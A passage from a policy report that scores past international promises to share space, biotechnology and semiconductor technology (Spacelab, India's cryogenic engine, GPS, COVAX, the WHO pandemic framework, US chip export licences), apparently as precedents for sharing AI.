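The Spacelab agreement of 1973 followed this principle. Europe would design the laboratory, build the first one at its own expense and hand it over to NASA, which would control its use. In return, NASA promised to buy at least one more and not to develop a competing laboratory. Both sides expected a European to join the first flight. NASA did buy a second laboratory, and the West German physicist Ulf Merbold flew on the first mission in November 1983. Douglas Lord, who ran the programme for NASA, compared Europe to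 a hired contractor that "would use its own money".

The smaller offer also helped Ariane. Spacelab's estimated cost in 1972 was about $200 million, compared with $500 million for the tug, and several historians think the saving made it easier for Europe to afford its own rocket too. If the United States had kept its original offer, Europe might not have been able to afford a competing rocket.

### The engine Russia promised to India

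India wanted to launch heavy communications satellites itself, and for this it needed a cryogenic engine. Such an engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which are stored at very low temperatures, and gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines. Frontline reports that a team of seven Indian engineers began studying the technology in 1971. According to The Wire Science, India started a development programme in 1986 but set it aside in favour of a foreign partnership.

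In 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) two engines and the technology to make more. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting states that restricts transfers of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. On 11 May 1992 the United States banned both organisations for two years from receiving licensed American exports and from selling to the United States, according to FAS's *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). A State Department spokesman said Washington could lift the sanctions if the sale ended.

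India argued that the engine was for civilian use, and critics of the American position had a good technical case. Fuelling a cryogenic rocket can take days, which makes it a poor weapon, and no country had put such an engine in a missile (The Week, *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR*, 2026). But the regime's members treated space rocket technology as missile technology because much of it can serve both purposes.

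Along with its threats, the United States offered Russia "billions" in possible contracts and the chance to launch American commercial satellites on Russian rockets, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. In July 1993 Russia agreed to freeze the Indian contract and renegotiate it. Russia could still sell India engines but would not transfer the know-how and equipment to make them. Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, told the Russian parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million and the Indian contract only $350 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He added that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor in the launch market.

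It is unclear how much India had already received. A Glavkosmos spokesman said that the company had transferred about 80 per cent of the technology and that the Indians were "ready to produce". An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest. Both statements appear in the Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. Both speakers had reasons to distort the facts, but India's later experience fits the American account better.

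Under the new contract Russia supplied seven engines for flight and at least one for ground testing. India used them in its rockets from 2001 while it developed its own engine, which failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded on 5 January 2014, almost 23 years after the original contract. The project might have taken a long time even with Russian help, but India set back its own work by pausing it to rely on a supplier. That setback is the loss *B* in the break-even formula.

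Russia also broke its promise under pressure from a stronger state, and none of the formulas discussed earlier account for such pressure. India could have judged Russia's intentions correctly and still lost the technology. India joined the missile regime in 2016. In December 2025, Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* reported a Russian deal for full transfer of a different engine, the kerosene-burning RD-191M. That deal is too recent to score.

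### Free navigation signals

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later Ronald Reagan's White House announced that civilian aircraft of all nations could use the Global Positioning System (GPS), an American military navigation system still under construction, once it became operational. The White House expected that to be in 1988. Reagan later offered to share missile defences with Moscow.

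The satellites arrived late, partly because the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 disrupted their launches, and the United States did not declare the system ready for initial use until December 1993. Civilians also received a less accurate service than the American military. From 1990 the armed forces added errors to the public signal, a practice called selective availability, to stop enemies from using it to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres.

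In March 1996 President Bill Clinton's administration said it intended to stop deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years. It did so in May 2000, and civilian accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold. The United States had also told the UN's civil aviation agency in 1994 that it would give at least six years' notice before ending the free service. In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to keep providing it.

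Washington had good reasons to keep this promise. Its own forces needed the satellites anyway, and additional users added nothing to the cost. American companies sold receivers, and users got a signal without learning how to build the system. Other powers still did not want to depend on GPS. The European Union built its own network, Galileo, partly because the American military controlled GPS, and China completed its global network, BeiDou, in 2020.

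### Partners in orbit, and China outside

In January 1984 Reagan invited American allies to join a permanent space station, which was supposed to be ready within a decade. Europe, Japan and Canada signed an agreement in 1988. Russia joined after talks on space cooperation with Washington. The United States had offered those talks in return for Russia's retreat from the Indian contract, and so helped to undo Russia's promise to India.

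Fifteen governments signed the final agreement for the International Space Station in 1998. Each partner contributes equipment and receives a share of laboratory space and crew time. Partners often cover their part of the running costs with cargo flights or hardware. Outside the Russian section, Europe's share is about 8 per cent and Japan's nearly 13 per cent.

The partners got their shares late. In 2001 the United States dropped the living quarters and rescue craft that would have let a larger crew stay aboard. The partners protested that a crew of three would spend most of its time on maintenance, leaving little for research. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 then halted construction. Europe's laboratory reached the station in February 2008, several years behind schedule, and a permanent crew of six began work in 2009. Partner astronauts have used the station regularly since.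 The United States now plans to replace the station with a privately owned outpost, according to Aviation Week's *NASA's Future In Low Earth Orbit Is Riding On Commercial Stations*, and the partners' existing shares may not carry over.

China was never promised a place on the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China or Chinese companies without special authorisation, and it has renewed the restriction ever since. China finished its own station, Tiangong, in late 2022. Chinese leaders had approved plans for a station in 1992, so the 2011 law cannot have been the original cause, though its critics sometimes blame it for Tiangong. Exclusion may have strengthened the leaders' resolve.

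### Seats on the way to the Moon

The American lunar programme, Artemis, continued the exchange of hardware for flights. In 2020 Europe agreed to build modules for Gateway, a planned station orbiting the Moon, and to keep supplying the service module that powers NASA's crew capsule. In return, NASA promised three European astronauts flights to Gateway. Canada promised a robotic arm for the station, Canadarm3, in exchange for two flights. Under a 2024 agreement, Japan is to supply a pressurised rover and NASA is to land two Japanese astronauts on the Moon.

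NASA cancelled its Gateway station in 2026 to build a base on the Moon's surface instead. Its inspector general found that contracts for cancelled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*, 2026). The American contractor Northrop Grumman is reusing technology from its Gateway module in demonstration missions for the new base (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions*, 2026). Europe's space agency, ESA, decided to keep building its Gateway hardware despite the cancellation (Lenta.ru, *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway*, 2026).

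The partners have received some of what NASA promised them. Canadian astronaut Jeremy Hansen flew around the Moon in April 2026. In June, NASA named the Italian Luca Parmitano as pilot of the next mission, Artemis 3, making him the first ESA astronaut on an Artemis crew. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, presented the seat as a first step in negotiations to put a European on the Moon, according to Space Daily's *On June 9, 2026, NASA named Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano as pilot* (2026).

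Aschbacher also argued that the cancellation showed how dependent Europe was on American decisions, asking "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?" (Jones, 2026, *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*). In September NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, warned that Europe's place in Artemis was not guaranteed and that the agency no longer wanted symbolic partners (Rochefort, 2026, *La douche froide*). In November Canada was still considering what to do with its $1.68 billion stake in Gateway and the robotic arm (Boucher, 2026, *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3's future*).

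This resembles the post-Apollo talks, but in 1972 Europe had not yet signed anything and could put its money into Ariane. By 2026 the partners had already built much of their hardware, which was designed for a station that only the United States could complete.

### Scoring the space promises

Several of the scores below depend on judgement. The offers of 1969 and 1970 count as cut back because American officials put them in writing and then narrowed them, though they were provisional and a lenient judge could treat them as opening bids that Europe never accepted. GPS missed its expected date by five years, but the White House had promised access when the system became operational, and the delay affected American forces too. A judge who believes Glavkosmos would score the promise of know-how to India as cut back instead of broken. Europe's seats count as cut back because Parmitano's flight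 partly replaces them, and the score would fall to broken if no other flights follow.

| Promise | Main conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US to Europe, 1969: a share in developing the shuttle, tug and station | Substantial European funding | Cut back |
| US to Europe, 1970: launches for peaceful satellites | Part in the post-Apollo programme; Intelsat's rules | Cut back |
| US to Europe, 1973: purchase of a second Spacelab | Europe pays for the first; NASA controls its use | Kept |
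| US to France and West Germany, 1974: launch of Symphonie | Experimental use; Intelsat's decisions if operational | Kept |
| USSR to India, 1991: rocket engines | Payment | Kept |
| USSR to India, 1991: know-how to make the engines | Payment; missile export rules applied later | Broken |
| US to all countries, 1983: free GPS for civilian aircraft | Less accurate than the military signal | Kept |
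| US to all countries, 1994: six years' notice before ending free GPS | None | Untested |
| US to all countries, 1996: end to deliberate GPS errors by 2006 | Yearly presidential review from 2000 | Kept |
| US to its partners, 1998: laboratory space and crew time on the station | Hardware and a share of running costs | Cut back |
| US to Canada, 2020: two flights to the Moon's vicinity | Robotic arm for Gateway | Cut back |
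| US to Europe, 2020: three flights to Gateway | Modules for Gateway and the crew capsule | Cut back |
| US to Japan, 2024: two landings on the Moon | Pressurised rover | Untested |

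## Were biotechnology promises kept?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is based on much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain but has no inspectors. Members give up germ weapons and, under Article III, may not help anyone else make them. In return, Article X promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology, the same phrase as in the nuclear treaty.

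The lack of inspectors matters because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official text, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug agency. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The programme relied little on foreign help, so Article X did not cause it. But the Soviet case gave exporting countries a strong reason not to treat a buyer's treaty membership as proof of good intentions.

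### A right to exchange that nobody can enforce

Like the nuclear treaty's duty to share, Article X specifies no quantity or date, and members' own reports give little evidence of whether they honour it. Review conferences have repeatedly asked governments to report what they do under Article X, but reporting is voluntary and most members don't do it regularly. The reports mostly list health aid and training that the donors would probably have provided anyway. In 2011 members agreed on a database to match offers of help with requests, but it attracted few entries.

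The longest dispute has been over export controls. The Australia Group, made up mostly of Western countries, has coordinated controls since 1985 on goods that could help a country make chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it added pathogens, toxins and equipment such as large fermenters. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other developing countries argued that this violated Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, because some members were restricting trade with others. The exporters replied that Article III requires them to be careful about what they sell. India sided with the critics for years, then joined the group in 2018.

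From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have addressed both complaints. Members would have declared their most sensitive laboratories and admitted visitors, and a new organisation would have promoted scientific cooperation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, which was about 200 pages long, and the plans for both inspections and cooperation collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats, would expose biodefence work and company secrets, and could weaken export controls.

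In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In 2024 the group came close to agreeing on a permanent mechanism for cooperation, but it can decide only by consensus, which it did not reach. The group was still meeting on 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention had no dedicated cooperation mechanism and no means of verifying compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

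Biotechnology has spread widely all the same. India makes more vaccine doses than almost any other country, and Cuba developed its own Covid-19 vaccines under an American embargo. The technology spread mostly through companies, universities and published research, and it is hard to credit Article X with any of this.

### Incentives for the poorest countries

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in 1995 and requires members to protect patents, including those on medicines. In return, Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, a category the UN defines, to help them build "a sound and viable technological base". The duty is binding but covers only incentives, and the text does not specify how many or how large.

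Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, examined all 56 reports that developed countries sent to the WTO from 1999 to 2007. For each programme reported, Moon recorded which countries it targeted and whether it passed on technical skills or knowledge.

| Programmes reported, 1999–2007 | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 292 | 100% |
| Aimed at the poorest WTO members | 90 | 31% |
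| Aimed at them and involving technology transfer | 64 | 22% |

Moon defined transfer generously, including scholarships in technical fields and support for schools. Even so, many of the reported programmes had little to do with Article 66.2. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, where Moon found no least developed countries. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer. Only Sweden explicitly linked a programme to the article.

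Moon's count relies on governments' own reports. Governments are likely to overstate their compliance, and half of the programmes were reported without a funding figure, so the count cannot show how much technology moved. It also cannot show what rich countries would have done without the article. Moon's *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011) updated the analysis and found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual.

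Later totals are much bigger. For 2018 to 2020 alone, the WTO (2023) counted more than 754 programmes in 25 reports, with Myanmar, Uganda and Cambodia among the main recipients. *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2* (van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 708 programmes from those years. The categories include trade and finance, intellectual property and social sciences, so a longer list does not necessarily mean that recipients got more technology.

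The LDC Group (2018), which represents the poorest members at the WTO, said that implementation of Article 66.2 still fell short of the article's letter and spirit. UNCTAD called the effects of eight special measures for these countries, including Article 66.2, largely symbolic. When Moon wrote in 2008, no country had brought a formal complaint, and the article's vague wording would have made one hard to win. *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026) reports that members have never carried out the review of implementation that the TRIPS agreement requires.

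### COVAX and its two billion doses

The promises about Covid-19 vaccines are much easier to check, because governments and agencies promised specific numbers of doses by specific dates. The most prominent came from COVAX, a scheme that the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic research fund CEPI set up in 2020. It was meant to buy vaccines in bulk and distribute them fairly, with donors paying for poorer countries' doses. To receive them, those countries had to submit a vaccination plan and agree to cover the manufacturers' legal liability.

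COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021.

| Date | Planned | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2021 | 640 million | 105 million |
| 8 September 2021 | no figure | 240 million |
| 17 November 2021 | no figure | 500 million |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | just under 1 billion |
| End of 2023 | no figure | almost 2 billion |

The June figures come from Verdict (2021), the September one from Gavi's *Joint COVAX statement* (2021) and the November one from Medical Xpress's *Covax hits 500 mn COVID-19 vaccine dose deliveries* (2021). In September, COVAX cut its forecast for 2021 to about 1.4 billion doses, as Paton (2021) reported in *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*. It missed the lower forecast too, reaching its billionth dose in mid-January 2022.

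The delay probably did more harm than the final shortfall. A dose in the spring of 2021 did much more good than one a year later, because most people who died of Covid-19 died before 2022, and by the time supplies became plentiful many people already had some immunity from earlier infection.

COVAX started with too little money. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion but paid only $400 million, according to Gavi's *COVAX resource mobilisation update* (2021). Rich countries had ordered early and directly from the manufacturers, so COVAX had to wait behind them. Gavi's head, Seth Berkley, also blamed production problems at AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson and slow regulatory approval of two other vaccines, according to DispatchLIVE's *Covax slashes vaccine delivery target* (2021).

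Signed contracts did not ensure delivery. Legally binding agreements covered 480 million of the 640 million doses that COVAX expected by June 2021. By September, AstraZeneca had delivered 64 million of the 170 million doses ordered from it, according to Airforce Technology (2021).

The worst failure involved India. In September 2020 Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the United Nations that India would use its vaccine industry to help all of humanity. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections soared at home, India held back exports and the institute stopped supplying COVAX. Verdict reported that by September the institute had delivered 15 per cent of the doses in its contract. Exports to COVAX resumed only in November.

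Modi's words were too vague to count as a promise, but they show that a general assurance offers little protection when a government's own voters are dying. India was not unusual in putting its voters first. The United States used its purchase contracts and its powers over industry to keep nearly all American-made doses at home until the spring of 2021. The European Union required licences for vaccine exports from January 2021, and in March Italy used this rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU exempted deliveries to poorer countries, so its rule did much less damage to COVAX than India's restrictions did.

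### What rich countries and China donated

As COVAX fell behind, governments promised to donate doses. At their June 2021 summit, the G7 countries committed to 870 million, with at least half due by the end of the year, according to *How the COVAX Facility works for global access to Covid vaccines*, a page from the German drug industry's association, vfa. By mid-August, about 90 million of the roughly 500 million doses due in 2021 had arrived, according to the IMF (2021). Deliveries then sped up sharply, and at their June 2022 summit the G7 leaders reported more than 1.1 billion doses. The G7 kept its promise, although most of the doses arrived after the worst months for many recipients.

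The United States missed the deadlines on two promises to share COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2021 President Joe Biden said it would send 80 million doses abroad by the end of June. Fewer than half had left the country by then, and the rest followed over the next few weeks. In September Biden raised the total pledge to 1.1 billion doses within a year. A year later the United States had shipped a little over 600 million.

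The European Union and its members first offered 100 million doses by the end of 2021, a pledge COVAX (2021) publicized in May. They passed that number before the deadline.

President Xi Jinping said in August 2021 that China would try to provide two billion Covid-19 vaccine doses to the world that year. The Chinese government says it met that goal, but independent trackers counted fewer, and most of the doses were sold. In November Xi promised Africa another billion doses, including 600 million as donations. By mid-2022 the Chinese government had reported sending fewer than 200 million to African countries.

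Some of the shortfall in 2022 came from falling demand, and by late that year many governments no longer wanted more vaccine. Poorer countries had already turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mainly because donors often sent them close to their expiry date and with little warning. Donors can fairly say that failing to deliver unwanted doses should not count as breaking a promise, but the same donors had been slow to send doses when demand was high.

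### Know-how for the South African hub

None of these pledges included the ability to make vaccines. In June 2021 the WHO announced a hub in South Africa to build this ability for messenger RNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of the virus. The biotechnology company Afrigen would develop the process in Cape Town, the manufacturer Biovac would scale it up, and the hub would then train producers in other developing countries.

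The hub received money, mainly from France, Germany, the European Union and Canada, and advice from university and government scientists. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech declined to share their production methods with it. Moderna had said in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic. This helped legally, but a patent does not explain how to run the process reliably at scale.

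Afrigen's scientists therefore worked from published information about Moderna's vaccine and made their first small batches by early 2022. But their vaccine was a new product that would need its own clinical trials, and the emergency ended before any dose reached the public. Afrigen then turned to other diseases, such as tuberculosis. The hub has passed on some of its new skills to partners in about fifteen countries.

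The companies preferred to keep control. Biovac got a contract to put Pfizer's vaccine into vials, the last step in production. BioNTech shipped prefabricated factory units to Rwanda and planned to have its own staff run them at first, an arrangement similar to the "black box" enrichment plants. In 2022 Moderna promised to build a factory in Kenya, but it shelved the plan two years later because demand had fallen.

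Governments could have pushed the companies harder, since public money had paid for much of the research. In 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend intellectual property rights on Covid-19 products. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines, but the decision WTO members reached in June 2022 mostly made it easier, for five years, to override vaccine patents. No country is known to have used the decision, which is unsurprising because manufacturers lacked the know-how to make the vaccines.

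### Trading virus samples for vaccine

The Covid-19 pledges were mostly gifts, so recipients had little to withhold if the doses were late. Developing countries do have leverage over makers of influenza vaccine, who need samples of the viruses circulating among people. Since the 1950s, laboratories around the world had sent samples free of charge to a WHO network, which passed them on to companies.

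At the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had more human deaths from the virus than any other country, and its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia could not have afforded the vaccine, and in a pandemic it might not have been able to buy any. Supari argued that countries own the viruses found on their territory. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists needed the samples to track how the virus was changing.

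Both arguments had merit, and negotiators took four years to settle the matter. During those years, the 2009 influenza pandemic showed that Indonesia's fears were reasonable. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, and the WHO distributed only 78 million donated doses, many after the peak.

In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that want them must sign a contract with the WHO. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10 per cent at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the sample-sharing network also together pay about $28 million a year towards preparedness.

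Companies have mostly paid, and the largest makers of influenza vaccine have signed contracts. Indonesia agreed to resume sharing samples. But no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so the vaccine commitments are untested.

Contracts signed before a crisis, which could also be used for promises to share AI, have a clear advantage over the Covid-19 pledges. The recipient has already given something valuable, and the company knows exactly what it owes. But COVAX had binding contracts too, and in 2021 they could not get doses past a government that had closed its border to exports. The influenza framework has the same weakness. It binds companies, but the states where their factories are can still stop shipments.

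### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which extends the influenza bargain to other diseases. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts to give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. In exchange they would get samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

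The agreement requires much less of governments. During a pandemic, each must "consider" setting aside part of its purchases for countries in need, and "should" avoid excessive stockpiles. Each must also promote technology transfer, but only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote in the official copy from the WHO (2025) defines as "willingly undertaken". A government could therefore comply fully with the technology transfer article even if no technology were transferred. Dawn reported that countries with large drug industries had strongly opposed compulsory transfer.

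Even the promise of doses is not yet in force. Article 12 leaves the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Members missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and extended it by a year.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the main dispute. More than 80 countries, many of them African, want standard contracts in the annex so that anyone who gets a sample or sequence owes something from the start. The European Union and other rich countries warn that blanket terms would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. African governments also want to keep samples and raw data in national or regional institutions, while the EU wants to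 build on existing laboratories and open databases.

The gap has narrowed a little. The new mandate explicitly requires negotiators to develop binding contracts, which makes it harder to fall back on voluntary pledges. In September 2026 nearly all the regional blocs pressed for such contracts (Cullinan, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, 2026). Negotiators have not yet settled whether the new system should exclude influenza viruses, which the 2011 framework already covers (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states still aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize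 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The WHO's pandemic agreement will not bind the United States, which stayed away from the final talks after President Donald Trump decided to leave the WHO, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. American companies could still choose to sign contracts with the WHO, but their government will not have promised to let them export the doses.

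### Scoring the biotechnology promises

The table leaves out Article X because it is a broad clause. Article 66.2 is harder to classify. It specifies the recipients and requires a specific act, so a country that offered no incentives would clearly have broken it. Most developed countries offered some incentives, but fewer than a quarter of the programmes in Moon's count did what the article describes, so this report counts the promise as cut back.

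Agencies ran COVAX, but it depended on the leading states' money and exports, and its target was those states' main collective commitment to poorer countries. China's pledge of two billion doses counts as kept only on China's own figures. On the independent trackers' figures, it would be rated as cut back. The American pledge for 2022 would score better if doses that recipients no longer wanted were excluded.

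| Promise | Main conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developed WTO members to the poorest, 1995: incentives for technology transfer | Recipients protect intellectual property, after long grace periods | Cut back |
| COVAX to its members, 2020: 2 billion doses in 2021 | Vaccination plan; cover for makers' liability | Cut back |
| G7 to poorer countries, 2021: 870 million doses by the end of 2022 | Mostly through COVAX | Kept |
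| US to other countries, 2021: 80 million doses by the end of June | None | Cut back |
| US to other countries, 2021: 1.1 billion doses by September 2022 | Mostly through COVAX | Cut back |
| EU to poorer countries, 2021: 100 million doses by the end of the year | Mostly through COVAX | Kept |
| China to other countries, 2021: 2 billion doses that year | Payment for most doses | Kept |
| China to Africa, 2021: 600 million donated doses | None stated | Cut back |
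| Influenza vaccine makers to the WHO, from 2011: a share of pandemic output | Access to virus samples | Untested |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025: access to 20 per cent of participating makers' output | Access to samples and sequences; annex and 60 ratifications | Untested |

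## Were semiconductor promises kept?

Governments own very little of the semiconductor technology they would be sharing. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC's factories rely on machines from Dutch, Japanese and American firms. A state can therefore usually promise only to license a company's exports, or not to block them. The United States makes many of these promises because it claims authority over foreign-made chips and tools that depend on American technology.

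Nuclear cooperation agreements did not count as promises because they only allow trade in general. A promise to license a named chip or buyer does count, because it is more specific and anyone can see when the government refuses or withdraws the licence. The government keeps such a promise by allowing the export, even if the buyer then rejects the goods.

### Cheap licences for friends, none for the Soviet bloc

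Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. In April 1952 it taught its manufacturing methods to engineers from about forty companies, some of them foreign, which had each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. The Japanese firm that became Sony took a licence soon afterwards. AT&T had reason to share the technology, since the US government had sued it for monopoly in 1949. The 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents to American companies for free.

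The Soviet bloc got no such access. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their export bans through a committee called CoCom, which kept advanced chips and chipmaking machines from communist countries until it closed in 1994. Soviet engineers copied Western chips, some of them stolen, but their chipmaking remained years behind.

Taiwan's semiconductor industry began in 1976, when ITRI, a government research institute, bought chipmaking technology from the American electronics company RCA. Under the contract, RCA trained about forty Taiwanese engineers and passed on a manufacturing process that was already out of date. ITRI opened a pilot plant in 1977 and launched TSMC ten years later. This was a full transfer of technology, and it eventually left the United States dependent on Taiwan for its best chips. RCA probably sold the know-how cheaply because nobody there foresaw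 this.

Bell Labs and RCA both delivered, but these were company contracts and the US government promised nothing, so neither belongs in the count.

### Exemptions for Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. This threatened some close partners, because Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, produced a large share of their chips in China, and TSMC had a plant in Nanjing. Within days Washington allowed all three to keep importing American tools for a year. It gave the Korean firms an exemption with no end date in October 2023, and gave TSMC one in 2024.

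In August 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the Korean exemptions, effective at the end of the year, calling them a loophole, and it soon withdrew TSMC's too. The department said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not tools to expand or upgrade them. The three companies then received licences covering 2026 only.

Samsung and SK Hynix hurried to buy equipment while they could. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that they raised spending at their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027 even as access to Western tools became less predictable. They also tested Chinese tools, which cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Western ones, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). If the tests go well, American tool makers could lose customers the controls did not target.

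The yearly licences also became a bargaining problem. SK Hynix wanted more American equipment for its plant in Dalian, partly to help fund a $45 billion factory that its subsidiary Solidigm planned in New York. In November, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reported that Washington was holding back its approval. A month later Solidigm gave up its option on the New York land, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese analysts had an obvious interest in blaming the export controls, but the New York governor's office also blamed the US administration. The Commerce Department had already ruled out expansion in 2025, so its refusal over Dalian was not a new breach.

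### The tier rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world into three groups. The United States and eighteen close partners could buy AI chips more or less freely. China, Russia and about twenty other countries could buy none. All other countries would need licences and face a ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each up to 2027. Governments and data-centre operators that met security conditions could buy more.

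Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still in the regulations in July 2026. Its text requires a licence worldwide, but BIS enforces this only for certain countries and for companies with Chinese or similar parents, according to a rule issued that month, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Some exporters apparently assumed that the pause also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and in May 2026 BIS had to say that it did not, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*.

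The tier rule's quotas were ceilings, not promises to share, and they were a new restriction for countries such as Switzerland and Poland, which had not needed licences before. Still, a government that had begun planning around its quota in January had to start again in May.

### Chips for the Gulf

During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and Emirati governments announced an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) names G42, an Emirati AI company, as leader of the project. It describes the partnership in terms of power rather than chips. According to press reports at the time, a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year from 2025, a fifth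 of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

The licences came slowly and were much smaller than promised. The first went to American companies in the autumn of 2025. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. On the same day, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026).

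In July 2026 BIS went further for the Emirates. The country's government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI no longer need licences for AI chips there (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). But G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The law firm Steptoe warns exporters in *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status* that the two approvals lapse automatically on that day unless BIS acts.

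It is harder to find out how many chips have arrived. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates, mostly under licences from the previous administration. In October 2026 the campus's first 200 megawatts were still due to start up that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Humain plans about 27,000 chips in up to 84 megawatts, beginning in the last quarter of 2026. At the same number of chips per megawatt, the campus's first 200 megawatts would hold about 64,000 chips, or an eighth of the Emirates' reported annual quota. This estimate is rough, because the two projects may use different equipment.

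Washington is only partly responsible for the gap. Chips can't be used without buildings and power, and the Emirates began to split the campus into smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

### Nvidia's chips for China

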